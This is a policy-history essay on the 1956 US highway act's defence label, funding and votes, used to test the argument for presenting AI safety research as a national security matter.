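# The defence label on the 1956 highway act and the case for presenting AI safety as national security

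## The argument from the highway act to AI safety

The Interstate Highway System is the national motorway network of the United States. Plans for it go back to the 1930s, but large-scale construction began only after President Dwight D. Eisenhower signed the Federal-Aid Highway Act on 29 June 1956. People usually tell its origin as a military story. *Dwight D. Eisenhower and the birth of the Interstate Highway System* (Lacy, 2018), published in an Army logistics magazine, gives the standard version. In 1919 Eisenhower, then a lieutenant colonel, crossed the country with an Army convoy of 79 vehicles, over unpaved roads and past bridges too low for the trucks. The trip took 62 days, according to a recent retelling, WTOP's *America 250* (2026). As supreme commander in the Second World War, he saw the German autobahn speed supplies to his armies. Then, in August 1953, the Soviet Union exploded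 a hydrogen bomb, and American officials had to ask how tens of millions of people could drive out of the cities in time. In this telling, the Cold War was the deciding factor, and Congress paid for the roads and named them the "National System of Interstate and Defense Highways".

People often add two claims to the story. One is that defence funds covered part of the original cost, which is supposed to explain the word "Defense" in the name. The other is that one mile in every five runs straight so that aircraft can land on it. The landing strips are a myth. No law, regulation or policy ever required them, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate Frequently Asked Questions*. The claim about defence funds matters more, because the lesson for AI policy depends on it.

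The programme was the largest American public works project up to that time. According to the National Archives' *National Interstate and Defense Highways Act (1956)*, Congress authorized $25 billion for fiscal years 1957 to 1969 for 41,000 miles of road. The federal government paid 90 percent of the construction cost, and the states, which built the roads and still own them, paid the rest. Arcadi (2022), in *Partisanship and Permanence*, compares the Eisenhower administration's estimate of $27 billion with the New Deal's public works appropriation of $3.3 billion in 1933.

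Presenting a civilian cause as a security issue appeals to anyone who wants money for it. Planetizen's *Let's Hope Trump Considers Infrastructure a National Security Issue Too* argued that the Interstates got their start as a security issue, so Congress might at last pass a comprehensive bill if the president came to see today's decaying infrastructure as one too. The case for presenting AI safety as national security uses the same reasoning.

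AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including harm that no one intends. Much of it concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. AI security is work to protect AI systems from attackers, and to protect people and states from hostile uses of AI. Roughly, only security work presupposes an enemy. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything has changed. The checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car may be safe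 in ordinary traffic but vulnerable to hackers, and a medical system may protect its data perfectly but still harm patients through its biases.

In practice people blur "safety" and "security". Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the security field, lists clearer language about "AI security" among its priority areas. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 members of the House of Representatives formed an AI safety caucus in November 2026, and that their announcement grouped together misuse, loss of control over advanced systems and threats to national security. Blurring the terms helps anyone who wants to present safety work as security work, but it also makes it hard to know afterwards which of the two a government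 has funded.

### Four ways to present a programme as defence

Presenting a programme as defence can mean four things. A defence label is a word such as "defense" or "security" in the name of a law, programme or institution. A defence justification is an argument, made to legislators or the public, that the programme serves national defence. Defence money is funding from the defence budget, whatever the programme is called. Defence control is the power of military or security agencies to set the programme's aims, standards or level of secrecy.

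A policy can have a defence label, a defence justification, defence funding or military control without having the other three. For example, the parliament of an invented country with a failing potato crop could pass a National Defence Potato Act, pay for it from the farm budget, debate only farm incomes and leave the agriculture ministry in charge. The programme would then have only the label. It would have only the justification if ministers argued that a country under siege must feed itself, and won a plain Potato Research Act that farm officials ran on farm money. It would have only the funding if a committee chairman short of farm funds put the plant breeders' salaries in the army's budget without mentioning soldiers. It would have only military control if the general staff chose the varieties and classified the yields, but the act had an ordinary name, the farm budget paid for it and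 nobody had argued for it on military grounds.

Real programmes usually mix these, and the mixture can change. Eisenhower's highway campaign began with a defence justification but no defence label. *Original Intent*, Weingroff's history for the Federal Highway Administration, lists the five problems Eisenhower put to the state governors in July 1954: deaths and injuries, congestion, courts clogged with traffic suits, the cost of moving goods on bad roads and, last, the "appalling inadequacies" of the network if atomic war came. When he sent Congress his plan seven months later, he warned that the existing roads would jam within hours of an attack, but the official name was still the National System of Interstate Highways.

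With AI, control is often the hardest of the four to judge from outside. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. That chairmanship is defence control only if it carries power over the aims, standards or secrecy of someone's work. A name is easy to adopt, whereas control can change what researchers study and whom they may tell.

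### Permission to spend and money to spend

The 1956 act was strictly an authorization, so it is imprecise to say that the word "Defense" won the roads their appropriations, or to write, as Lacy does, of "the 1956 appropriation". The difference determines where to look for any effect of the name.

Congress normally spends in two steps. It first passes an authorization, a law that creates or continues a programme and permits it to spend, often naming a sum. The authorization provides no money by itself (Saturno 2023, *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*). A separate law, the appropriation, provides the money. Some programmes are authorized but never funded. In the infrastructure act of 2021, Congress authorized $100 million a year for research centres on the resilience of transport but then appropriated none of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation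 Reauthorization* (2026).

The federal AI standards office is a current example. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to authorize funding for the office, then called the Center on AI Standards and Innovation, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. (By November it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).) Even if both chambers passed the bill, the office would get none of that money until Congress appropriated it.

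Highways work differently because of contract authority, a device from 1922 that allows federal money to be committed before Congress appropriates it. Davis (2007), in *The Origins of Transportation Contract Authority*, traces it to a quarrel between committees. The Senate had voted to appropriate $50 million for roads directly, while the House wanted only an authorization. Their negotiators settled on an authorization with a new rule that made a state's project a contractual obligation of the federal government once the Secretary of Agriculture, who then ran the road programme, approved it. The state could then hire contractors immediately, and Congress would have to provide the money when the bills came due. Congress paid the first $50 million in two halves, the second in the appropriations for fiscal 1926. If it had refused, the states could have sued; today, a standing appropriation for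 court judgments would pay what they were owed. In 1925 Congress extended the rule to all future highway authorizations.

*Federal-aid Financing Procedures*, a federal guide, dates the device to the highway act of 1921, but according to Davis that act carried an ordinary one-year appropriation, so 1922 is the better date.

The 1956 act authorized a sum for the Interstates for each year, beginning with $1 billion for fiscal 1957, and the states could begin to sign contracts on the strength of that authorization. The text describes each sum only as "authorized to be appropriated", which for most programmes would mean that the main contest over money was still to come. The Federal Highway Administration's *Financing Federal-aid Highways* treats the authorizing act as the most crucial step for roads, and adds that other programmes may depend far more on the appropriations act. So if the word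 "Defense" did win money for the Interstates, it must have done so mainly in the authorization and tax votes of 1955 and 1956, because later appropriations largely paid debts that the government already owed.

A new AI safety programme could hardly get the same treatment. Davis notes that since 1974 the rules of both chambers have barred new contract authority unless it is subject to available appropriations. The programme's sponsors would normally have to win the authorization and then win the money separately, usually every year, so a national security label would have to keep helping them after the first vote, unlike the defence label in 1956.

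### The argument in five steps

Stated in full, the argument from the highways to AI safety has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The Interstate programme had a defence label and defence money.
2. The label and the money won the programme its support.
3. The price, in distorted priorities, was acceptable.
4. AI safety resembles the highway programme in the respects that matter.
5. So advocates should present AI safety as national security.

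The statute book and the federal accounts can settle premise 1. The act's name is simple to check. The claim about defence money is true only if the accounts show an appropriation or transfer from the defence budget. If the money came from elsewhere, that claim is false, even though the act has the defence label.

Premise 2 is a causal claim, which is harder to establish. According to the National Archives page, several attempts to pass a national highway bill failed between 1954 and 1956, so the failed bills can be roughly compared with the one that passed. If they were all justified by the same talk of atomic attack, that justification cannot explain why only one passed, which leaves the label and the money as the only possible explanations. The premise would also be weaker if most legislators already wanted the roads and disagreed about something else, and Arcadi describes a fight centred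 on bonds and taxes. Records showing that members came to support the bill because of the word "Defense", or because the Pentagon was paying, would support the premise.

Whether the defence label's drawbacks were acceptable depends on what civilian engineers would have built on their own. Routes or pavements that the military demanded and ordinary drivers did not need would count as distortions, as would useful work left undone to make room for them. If the armed services had little control over the highways, the case would show that the label does little harm without military control, but researchers who accepted both might face far more harm. For AI, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that military safety standards, which define how much risk is acceptable, can set precedents for evaluating civilian systems.

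Premise 4 depends on which respects matter when comparing highways with AI safety. A road built for tanks also serves lorries. Security funding may not help misalignment research in the same way, because an agency focused on enemies could pay to protect AI systems from theft and neglect systems that go wrong without an enemy's involvement. Evidence that security agencies do neglect that work would seriously weaken the premise. The United States could also build Interstates without Soviet consent, whereas some of what AI safety advocates want may depend on rival states all showing restraint. If those states see a security programme as a threat, the comparison with roads fails in an important respect.

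Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion would need a comparison with the alternatives. Advocates could present AI safety as consumer protection or public health, and might gain as much with fewer drawbacks. An AI safety institute that gained money without any security label would count against the advice, as would one that took the label and gained nothing. The advice is also vague until its supporters say which of the four things they mean, since someone could justify the research to Congress on defence grounds and still oppose defence control of it.

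To "securitise" AI is to present it as an existential threat so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht complains that people in AI policy have moved from asking whether to do this to asking how best to do it. He thinks their conviction is not fully justified. When he wrote, the security contracts he could point to were a tiny part of the American defence budget. If AI firms with products to sell to the military received so little, the sponsors of a safety programme could not count on getting much money by relabelling it as national security.

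## What the 1956 law said about defence and who paid for the roads

Congress gave the Interstate roads a defence label, but did not put that label on the law itself. People who bought fuel, tyres and lorries paid for the roads through taxes. The argument's first premise, that the programme had both a defence label and defence money, is therefore right about the label but wrong about the money.

### The name of the law and the name of the roads

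The U.S. Congress passed the *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956* (1956) as Public Law 84-627, at volume 70, page 374 of the Statutes at Large. Its long title is nearly fifty words about amending a road act of 1916, authorizing money for highways and raising revenue from taxes on motor fuel, tyres, lorries and buses, and does not include the word "defense". Title I, which contains the building programme, has the short name Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956. Title II, the Highway Revenue Act, contains the taxes. The National Archives uses "National Interstate and Defense Highways Act" as the heading of a page on the law, but acknowledges there that it is only a popular name.

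The two chambers disagreed about the short title only over the word "Aid". The House had called its version the Federal Highway Act of 1956, but the final act used the Senate's wording, according to the report of the negotiators who merged the two bills, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal-Aid Highway and Highway Revenue Acts of 1956* (1956).

In section 108(a), Congress declared it essential to the national interest to finish the "National System of Interstate Highways" early, and aimed to do so in about thirteen years. It then renamed the network the "National System of Interstate and Defense Highways", citing "its primary importance to the national defense". It then shortened the new name to "Interstate System" for the rest of the act, so the authorizations, construction standards and taxes all refer to the network without the word "Defense".

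The new name came from the House bill by George Fallon, the Maryland Democrat who chaired the roads subcommittee. The Senate's version kept the old name, including in the tax provisions. When negotiators merged the bills, they replaced the old name in those provisions with the short form.

Congress mentioned defence again in section 116(a). It called for faster work on all federally aided highways, including local feeder roads, because many of them could not meet the needs of "local and interstate commerce, the national and the civil defense".

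Neither passage affected how Congress divided the Interstate money among the states. Congress used two formulas in turn, and neither included military need. For the first three years, it divided half the money by population and half by an old formula for main roads. That formula gave equal weight to population, area and the length of rural mail routes, so about a sixth of the total depended on mail routes. From fiscal 1960, each state's share depended on the estimated cost of finishing its part of the network.

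The highway act of 1944, which created the network on paper, already provided that it should "serve the national defense", as Arcadi notes. Arcadi adds that the 1956 act moved the word from the statute's description to its title, but the act put it in the network's title, not the statute's. The 1944 wording brought in little money, and for most of the next twelve years the network had hardly any funding of its own. Congress first set money aside for the Interstates in 1952, and the Federal Highway Administration calls the sum, $25 million a year, a "token amount".

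### From the petrol pump to the contractor

Motorists had paid a federal fuel tax since 1932, but the revenue went into the general fund, which paid for most federal spending, including roads. Legislators used the fuel tax as a rough guide to how much to spend on roads, as Wheeler (1978) explains in *Highway Assistance Programs*, a history for the Congressional Budget Office. No law linked the two until Title II of the 1956 act.

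Congress first raised the taxes on road users. Wheeler gives the old and new rates:

| Tax | Before | From 1 July 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol, diesel and special motor fuels | 2 cents a gallon | 3 cents a gallon |
| Tyres for highway vehicles | 5 cents a pound | 8 cents a pound |
| Rubber for retreading tyres | none | 3 cents a pound |
| New lorries, buses and trailers | 8 percent of the manufacturer's price | 10 percent |
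| Yearly use of vehicles over 26,000 pounds | none | $1.50 per 1,000 pounds |

The act raised the federal petrol tax from 2 cents a gallon to 3 cents, so a driver who bought 700 gallons a year paid $21 instead of $14. The old tax was due to fall to 1.5 cents in April 1957, according to the Senate Finance Committee's report on the bill, *To Amend and Supplement the Federal-Aid Road Act Approved July 11, 1916* (1956). Without the act, the driver's yearly bill would therefore have dropped to $10.50, half of what it was under the act. The tax on a set of tyres weighing 100 pounds in all rose from $5 to $8. The owner of a 40,000-pound lorry paid the extra cent on every gallon and a new charge of $60 a year.

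Where the money went changed more than the amount. The driver's $14 had gone into the general fund, but the whole $21 now counted towards the Highway Trust Fund, a federal account for highway aid. Sellers still paid the tax to the Treasury, which credited the fund with an amount equal to the receipts from the listed taxes. This arrangement was to last until mid-1972, by which time Congress expected the network to be complete. Some motoring taxes stayed outside the fund. The 10 percent tax on new cars, for instance, went into the general fund until Congress repealed it in 1971.

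The Senate Finance Committee expected the Trust Fund to take in $38.2 billion over its sixteen years. Existing taxes would supply $23.7 billion of this, and the new and increased taxes $14.5 billion.

The fund was a late addition. Representative Hale Boggs, who wrote the tax bill, at first planned to put the new tax money into the general fund, where the old money went, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Highway Policy Under President Eisenhower, 1955-1956*, a history that draws on government archives. Treasury staff drafted a plan for a trust fund in February 1956. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey asked for one at a House hearing six days later, and the House tax committee added it in March. In Wheeler's view, the fund gave planners a source of money that would last as long as the construction, and it made motorists less resistant to higher taxes because they knew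 the money would go to roads.

Once the federal Bureau of Public Roads had approved a project, the state hired a contractor to build the road, paid the bills and claimed most of the money back. For a stretch of Interstate that cost $1 million, the Bureau repaid $900,000 out of the Trust Fund and the state paid the other $100,000. States with a lot of untaxed federal land paid a smaller share, down to 5 percent. A state short of cash could ask for an advance, which the negotiators wanted to limit to a quarter of its allotment for the year.

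Section 209(g), the Byrd Amendment, also limited how fast the money could be spent. Under the House bill, the Trust Fund would have balanced over the sixteen years but borrowed from the general fund partway through, and Humphrey estimated the deficits at about three-quarters of a billion dollars a year. He wrote privately to Senator Harry Byrd of Virginia, who chaired the Finance Committee and hated public debt, to ask him to address the deficits, and Byrd responded with the amendment.

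The Treasury Secretary estimates how much the Trust Fund will have left for the Interstates after paying all its other bills. If that won't cover the year's Interstate authorization, the Secretary of Commerce must cut every state's Interstate allotment by the same proportion. Suppose Congress had authorized $2.2 billion for the year and the fund could support only $1.65 billion. Each state would get 75 percent of its allotment, and the rest later if receipts improved.

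Only the Interstates could face this cut. The same fund also paid for the older primary, secondary and urban roads, as the Senate Finance Committee's *Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1959* (1959) shows, and those roads were funded first. If money ran short, the network that Congress had described as primarily important to national defence would have to wait while the fund paid for feeder roads. That would be a strange arrangement if defence had been the reason for the funding.

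Federal estimates from June 1956, which the Eno Center for Transportation reproduces, projected that the rule would push $3.8 billion of Interstate money from the 1960s into the 1970s. Congress suspended the rule for fiscal 1959 and 1960, but Wheeler treats this as an anti-recession measure and does not mention defence. The estimated cost of the network had risen from $27 billion in 1956 to about $41 billion in 1958. Congress again charged motorists, raising the fuel tax to 4 cents a gallon, so the driver who bought 700 gallons paid $28.

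### The claim that defence funds paid for part of it

People who claim that defence funds paid some of the original cost usually don't give a year, a sum or an appropriation. The claim is hard to reconcile with the accounts. In 1958 the Trust Fund covered about 95 percent of federal highway authorizations, according to Wheeler, and all of its listed revenue came from taxes on road users. The programmes that stayed in the general fund were mostly for roads in places like national parks, forests and Indian reservations.

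The negotiations also suggest that the defence budget did not pay for the roads. In the autumn of 1955, after the House had voted down that year's highway bill, a Cabinet committee that included the Defense Department looked for another way to fund the programme and proposed higher taxes on petrol, tyres, retreading rubber, lorries and buses. The Eno Center's history of the search for funding, from the administration's original bond plan to the final bill, describes no option that drew on the defence budget. Federal spending totalled $70.6 billion in fiscal 1956, so a defence contribution large enough to matter to a $24.8 billion programme would have been hard to overlook.

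The act and these histories contain no record of a transfer or appropriation from the defence budget to the Interstates. The military may have paid for the odd junction near a base, but it did not fund the programme. The claim that it did also fails to explain the name, because Congress gave the network's importance to defence as its reason in section 108(a) and did not refer to who was paying.

One guess is that the story started when people confused the Interstates with defence access roads, which serve military bases and weapons plants and have had their own federal money. The 1956 act authorized money for roads through forests, parks, Indian reservations and other public land, but it did not separately authorize money for roads to bases.

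The act did divert money from the general fund, which paid for the armed forces among other things. The $23.7 billion that the Senate Finance Committee expected from existing taxes would otherwise have gone into that fund. Treasury officials had resisted such a diversion in November 1955 because it would increase the deficit. But the act did not reduce any defence appropriation.

The armed forces may also have paid towards the roads through fuel tax. The negotiators' text from the U.S. House of Representatives applied the full 3-cent tax to vehicles owned by the United States when they used the highways. Unless another rule exempted it, the Army therefore paid into the Trust Fund on the same terms as any haulier when its lorries used public roads. This is the only way the act itself could have brought defence money to the Interstates.

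Premise 1 holds only for the 1956 act's defence label, so anyone who wants the Pentagon's budget to fund AI safety research will need a different precedent. Congress has used the defence budget for civilian purposes in other cases, including breast cancer research.

### Why the federal share was 90 percent

The unusually generous federal share of 90 percent seems to have come from the states' reluctance to raise taxes rather than from defence. For decades the federal government and the states had split the cost of federally aided roads equally. Congress raised the federal share for the Interstates to 60 percent in 1954. When Eisenhower began to promote a much larger programme, the governors told him they did not want to have to raise state taxes to match the federal money, according to the Federal Highway Administration. The president's advisory committee, under the retired general Lucius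 Clay, therefore chose a federal share that would leave the states paying roughly what they already had to pay under the 1954 act.

A 10 percent share would more than double what the states had to contribute. Under the 1954 act they had to add about $117 million a year to $175 million of federal money. Clay's committee expected the network to cost $27 billion over ten years, which put the states' 10 percent at $270 million a year. But if the federal share had stayed at 60 percent, the states would have owed more than $1 billion a year, so the governors got most of what they wanted.

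Congress rejected Clay's plan for raising the money but kept his proposal that the federal government pay 90 percent of the cost. The Federal Highway Administration attributes the 90 percent share to the programme's importance to national goals. Defence was certainly one of those goals, given the wording of section 108(a), but so was commerce, and Congress gave no reason for the share in section 108(e), which sets it.

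The two chambers' bills offer a rough check on whether the word "Defense" helped secure the federal money. Both set the federal share at 90 percent. The House bill, which used the new name, authorized $24.825 billion for the Interstates over thirteen years, 0.3 percent more than the $24.75 billion in the Senate bill, which did not use it. The comparison is imperfect because the Senate was amending a House bill that already contained the name. It also tests only the label. Committees in both chambers had held hearings on Clay's proposals, which included the case for evacuating cities, and that argument could have helped either bill.

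## Whether the defence label won the votes in Congress

Congress voted several times on the Interstate programme between May 1955 and June 1956. Some versions put the word "Defense" in the network's name and others did not, so the votes are a rough test of whether the word won support. It seems to have made little difference. Bills without the word in the name both passed and failed, and the House rejected the first bill that included it by more than two to one.

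Three proposals competed in 1955. Under the Clay plan, which Eisenhower backed, a federal corporation would sell bonds to pay for the roads and repay the lenders from the existing fuel tax over about thirty years. Albert Gore of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's roads subcommittee, wrote a smaller bill that gave the Interstates $7.75 billion over five years. It contained no taxes, because the Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House. Fallon's bill covered the whole network and paid for it with higher taxes on road users. Weingroff, in *Kill The Bill*, and the Eno Center for Transportation record the main votes:

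| Proposal | Network's name | Defence justification | Financing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay plan, Senate, 25 May 1955 | Interstate | Evacuation of cities, among other reasons | Bonds | Failed, 31 to 60 |
| Gore bill, Senate, 25 May 1955 | Interstate | Senators heard the same case | No new taxes | Passed by voice vote |
| Clay plan, House, 27 July 1955 | Interstate | Evacuation of cities, among other reasons | Bonds | Failed, 193 to 221 |
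| Fallon bill, House, 27 July 1955 | Interstate and Defense | Committee report cites defence as the reason for the name | New taxes, heaviest on lorries | Failed, 123 to 292 |
| Revised bill, House, 27 April 1956 | Interstate and Defense | One of several reasons the administration gave | New taxes, lighter on lorries, reserved for roads | Passed, 388 to 19 |
| Senate version, 29 May 1956 | Interstate | One of several reasons the administration gave | Much the same taxes, with a limit on spending | Passed by voice vote |
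| Final text, Senate, 26 June 1956 | Interstate and Defense | One of several reasons the administration gave | House taxes, Senate limit on spending | Passed, 89 to 1 |

On 29 May 1956 the Senate passed the full programme, new taxes included, without a recorded vote, in a version that kept the old name. According to the Eno Center, senators spent almost the whole debate on the size and weight of lorries and on whether contractors must pay the locally prevailing wage. The vote is an imperfect test of whether the label mattered, because senators were amending a House bill that had the new name. Still, it is hard to believe that the programme needed the word "Defense" to pass the Senate.

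The Senate had rejected the Clay plan a year earlier because of the borrowing. Byrd calculated that interest would come to $11.5 billion, or 55 cents for every dollar borrowed. The administration also proposed to leave the bonds out of the national debt, although everyone assumed that the government would rescue the corporation if it could not pay. Joseph Campbell, Eisenhower's newly confirmed appointee as Comptroller General, told Gore's subcommittee that the omission might obscure the true state of the government's debts. The plan received 31 votes, from 30 Republicans and John F. Kennedy.

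### Fallon's new name and the defeat of July 1955

After the Senate vote, Fallon saw that the Clay plan was unlikely to become law even if the House passed it, so he wrote his own bill. He put "Defense" in the network's name and in the bill's title, the National System of Interstate and Defense Highways Act of 1955. His committee explained in its report that the network was so important to national defence that its name should change. This failed bill displayed the label more prominently than the 1956 act, which used it only for the network.

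On 27 July the House voted first on the Clay plan, under the old name, and then on Fallon's bill. Weingroff quotes a count by party from the *New York Times*. Seven Democrats voted for the Clay plan, so the other 186 votes came from Republicans. Fallon's bill got 94 Democratic votes and only 29 Republican ones. If the new name won votes, one would expect it to win them among Republicans, since their own president was warning about atomic attack. But Republican support was 157 votes lower for the bill with "Defense" in its name. The Republicans preferred bonds to new taxes, and the name did not visibly change their minds.

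The defeat astonished almost everyone. Speaker Sam Rayburn had predicted that the bill would pass, and Byrd had already called a meeting of the Senate Finance Committee to deal with the bill's taxes. The day before the defeat, the House had voted 274 to 128 to debate the bill under a rule that barred amendments to those taxes.

Meanwhile, the people who would have to pay the taxes had organized against them. At the existing rates, a lorry that burned 10,000 gallons of diesel and wore out 1,000 pounds of large tyres in a year would have owed $250 in federal tax. Fallon first proposed to raise the tax on diesel from 2 cents to 5 cents a gallon and on large lorry tyres from 5 cents to 15 cents a pound, which would have increased the total to $650. (The Eno Center gives the proposed diesel rate as 6 cents, which would make it $750.) The committee softened the taxes before the vote, including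 halving the rise for diesel, but this did not win the truckers over.

The American Trucking Associations, the industry's lobby, called the taxes "confiscatory, ruinous and unjustified". Nearly 500 truckers came to Washington. They parked a truck outside the Capitol and covered its trailer with 3,212 dollar bills, as many as would fit, to represent the $4,480 in tax that the owner of a big truck had to pay before earning anything. Members of Congress reported receiving about 100,000 telegrams from truckers, 10,000 of them sent to Fallon. The lobby's president, Neil Curry, complained afterwards that 1 percent of vehicles would have had to supply 26 percent of the extra revenue.

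The truckers and their allies in the oil and tyre businesses wanted the roads, but there was a dispute over how much of the cost each group should pay. The journalist Theodore White, whose account Weingroff draws on, put the truckers, tyre dealers, independent oil dealers and diesel manufacturers on one side and the railways, the American Automobile Association and most state highway officials on the other. The railways competed with lorries for freight and wanted truckers to pay for the thicker pavements and stronger bridges that heavy vehicles need. Representative Tom Steed of Oklahoma tried at the last minute to shift some of the tyre tax from lorries to cars, but the rule for the debate barred his amendment, which the American Automobile Association also opposed.

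Another explanation for the defeat is that Rayburn had let Fallon's Public Works Committee write the taxes, a job that traditionally belonged to the Ways and Means Committee. Frank Turner, the federal road official who helped Fallon draft the bill, believed this was why the bill failed. The members of Ways and Means also assigned seats on other committees, he said, so when they let it be known that they wanted the bill to fail, everyone else obeyed. The Eno Center objects that only the Democrats on Ways and Means assigned seats, since Republicans used a separate body, and that 12 of the committee's 15 Democrats voted for the bill.

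Clifford Davis, a Tennessee Democrat on the roads subcommittee, gave a more modest account. According to a U.S. Department of Transportation history, he told state highway officials that he had voted no because his committee had heard only twelve hours of evidence on the taxes and had no experience writing them. White added that the White House decided too late that Fallon's bill was better than none. By the time the message reached Republican leaders on the floor, their members were already voting against the bill.

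These accounts differ on who was to blame, but all concern taxes, procedure or party tactics. No one seems to have blamed the defeat on doubts about the network's military value.

### What changed before April 1956

Fallon was pessimistic after the 1955 vote. The same members would be back in January, and he could not see why they would vote for taxes in an election year when they had just refused to. Yet nine months later the revised bill got 388 votes, 265 more than its predecessor. Its spending and new taxes were about the same as before. The network's name was also the same, so the name cannot explain the added votes.

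Several other things did change. The proposed taxes on truckers fell the most. Boggs's bill for Ways and Means cut the taxes on diesel and large tyres to the rates that became law. The lorry that would have owed $650 under Fallon's first proposal would now owe $380, plus the new yearly charge on heavy vehicles. Truckers had said over the winter that they would accept a rise of a cent or two in the fuel tax if others paid it too. By the time Ways and Means reported the bill in March 1956, the industries that had fought the first bill had approved the new rates in private meetings.

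Having the tax committee write the bill also ended the quarrel over jurisdiction. Every member of Ways and Means voted to send the bill to the House, and its Republican members claimed credit for the Highway Trust Fund, which reserved the road taxes for roads. Boggs told the House that motorists would now know that their taxes would be spent on their own convenience and safety, which answered an old complaint from highway users.

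Members from cities also had a better idea of what they would get. In September 1955 the Bureau of Public Roads chose the last 2,300 miles of the network, all of them urban, and published maps of the planned routes in 100 urban areas. It sent each member of Congress a copy of the maps, known as the Yellow Book, according to another of Weingroff's histories. Only about 13 percent of the mileage was urban, but Mayor Ben West of Nashville told the House roads subcommittee in 1956 that cities would receive some $14 billion of the $25 billion in federal money. The House also changed the formulas for dividing the money in ways that favoured urban areas.

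The administration had given up on bonds as well. In 1955 Republicans could vote for their president's plan and then vote against the Democrats' taxes. In January 1956 Republican leaders agreed that the administration should yield to the Democrats on taxes and help write them. This may have mattered as much as anything the truckers did, since 164 Republicans had voted against Fallon's bill and only 19 members from both parties combined voted against the revised version.

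These changes all happened in the same few months, so no one can say how many votes each one won. The historian Mark Rose, whom Weingroff quotes, attributed the success to "providing something for everyone without imposing high taxes on truckers". That seems about right, though it gives too little weight to the Republicans' retreat on bonds. This history does not support Premise 2, that the label and the money won the programme its backing. The defence budget supplied no money, and the label was already in place when the House voted the programme down.

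### How much of the case for the roads was about defence

Eisenhower regularly gave defence as a reason for the roads, but almost always alongside other reasons. In 1954 he put five "penalties" of bad roads to the governors, and the danger of atomic war came last. In the message that accompanied the Clay plan, evacuation was the third of four reasons, after accidents and the cost of driving on poor surfaces. His economic report of January 1956 listed five aims for the network, including stronger defences, less congestion and fewer deaths.

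The Clay Committee made the most specific military argument. It reported that federal policy was to move at least 70 million people out of target areas if an attack came or was threatened. The committee said the existing roads could not carry them, so the government needed to improve all 40,000 miles quickly, including the connections into the cities. It called the civil defence question "of utmost importance".

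But the committee's report began with traffic congestion. Americans had 58 million registered vehicles in 1954, and the committee forecast 81 million by 1965. It also estimated that better roads would save drivers as much as a penny a mile in running costs. Americans drove 557 billion miles in 1954, so the saving would be about $5.6 billion a year, or $56 billion over ten years. Over the same ten years, the committee expected planned spending on all American roads to fall $54 billion short of what they needed. The $56 billion estimate is generous, because drivers could not save the full penny until the roads were finished. Still, on the committee's figures, the programme would pay for itself through drivers' savings, without counting any benefit from evacuation.

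City officials argued for the roads on the grounds of both evacuation and everyday traffic. In 1955 the American Municipal Association, which represented 12,000 municipalities, warned that an evacuation on existing roads would lead to "millions of additional casualties". But Weingroff reports that when a senator's question turned to evacuation, Mayor William Kemp of Kansas City answered "that is not all of it. We need it every day". West combined the two arguments a year later. He told the House subcommittee that city officials could barely get commuters home to the suburbs in the evening, and asked how they could empty a whole city in an emergency. Because the same roads would help with both problems, defence was an easy argument to add, and it is hard to tell whether it persuaded anyone.

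Vice President Richard Nixon, who delivered Eisenhower's speech to the governors, made a different Cold War argument. As Arcadi describes the speech, Nixon presented the highways as proof that a free-enterprise country could plan on a grand scale without turning socialist, and as an advertisement for "the superiority of our form of government". This argument served to make $50 billion of public works respectable to conservatives who had spent twenty years attacking the New Deal, and had little to do with moving troops or civilians.

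Eisenhower also had a mostly private reason, according to his biographer Stephen Ambrose, whom Weingroff cites. He wanted to speed up road building when jobs were scarce and slow it down when they were plentiful. In November 1955 he sent word to the Commerce Department to plan for this. His economic adviser Gabriel Hauge called it "the fundamental purpose of the plan in the initial instance". Hauge's job may have inclined him to see it that way, but if he was even partly right, the public case left out one of the president's main motives.

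The political scientist Charles Zug goes further in his 2024 book on Eisenhower and the highway act. *Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Highway Act*, the Jack Miller Center's summary of the book, calls Eisenhower's own effort to expand the highways between 1952 and 1955 a "dismal failure" and credits congressional Democrats with writing the bill that passed. In a talk for the radio programme Our American Stories, Zug also gives credit to two of Eisenhower's Cabinet secretaries, George Humphrey at the Treasury and Sinclair Weeks at Commerce. He says they worked out the tax-financed bill with Gore and other members of Congress while the president was recovering from a heart attack.

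Zug also doubts the traditional story that the German autobahns inspired the programme. He finds "precious little" in the archives to support it, and traces it to a line in the memoirs Eisenhower wrote after he left office. The Eisenhower Library's *Interstate Highway System* repeats the story and adds that Eisenhower considered the new highways essential to a strong national defence.

One contemporary report counts against Zug. On 21 February 1955 Eisenhower invited Democrats from the public works committees to the White House. According to Weingroff, the truckers' newspaper *Transport Topics* reported that he told them how quickly military supplies had moved along the autobahns and how poorly American roads compared. So he was telling the story while he was trying to sell the plan. That does not prove that the autobahns gave him the idea, which is what Zug disputes.

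The meeting is also a small test of the military argument. Gore heard it from Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe. By his own account, Gore then questioned him closely about how the government could borrow the money without adding to the national debt. Eisenhower agreed that it would be a debt but said it would not be part of the national debt. Three months later the Senate rejected Eisenhower's plan and passed Gore's bill.

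### The reasons members gave

If the label had won votes, some members should have said so. The clearest statement is in the report by Fallon's committee, which gave defence as the reason for the new name but did not say that the name would change any member's vote. In 1956 Weeks told the House subcommittee that better highways were vital for "both economic development and national defense" and would reduce deaths and injuries. He then spent most of his statement on the timetable, how to divide the money among the states and whether to repay states for toll roads they had already built. Members questioned him mainly about the toll roads.

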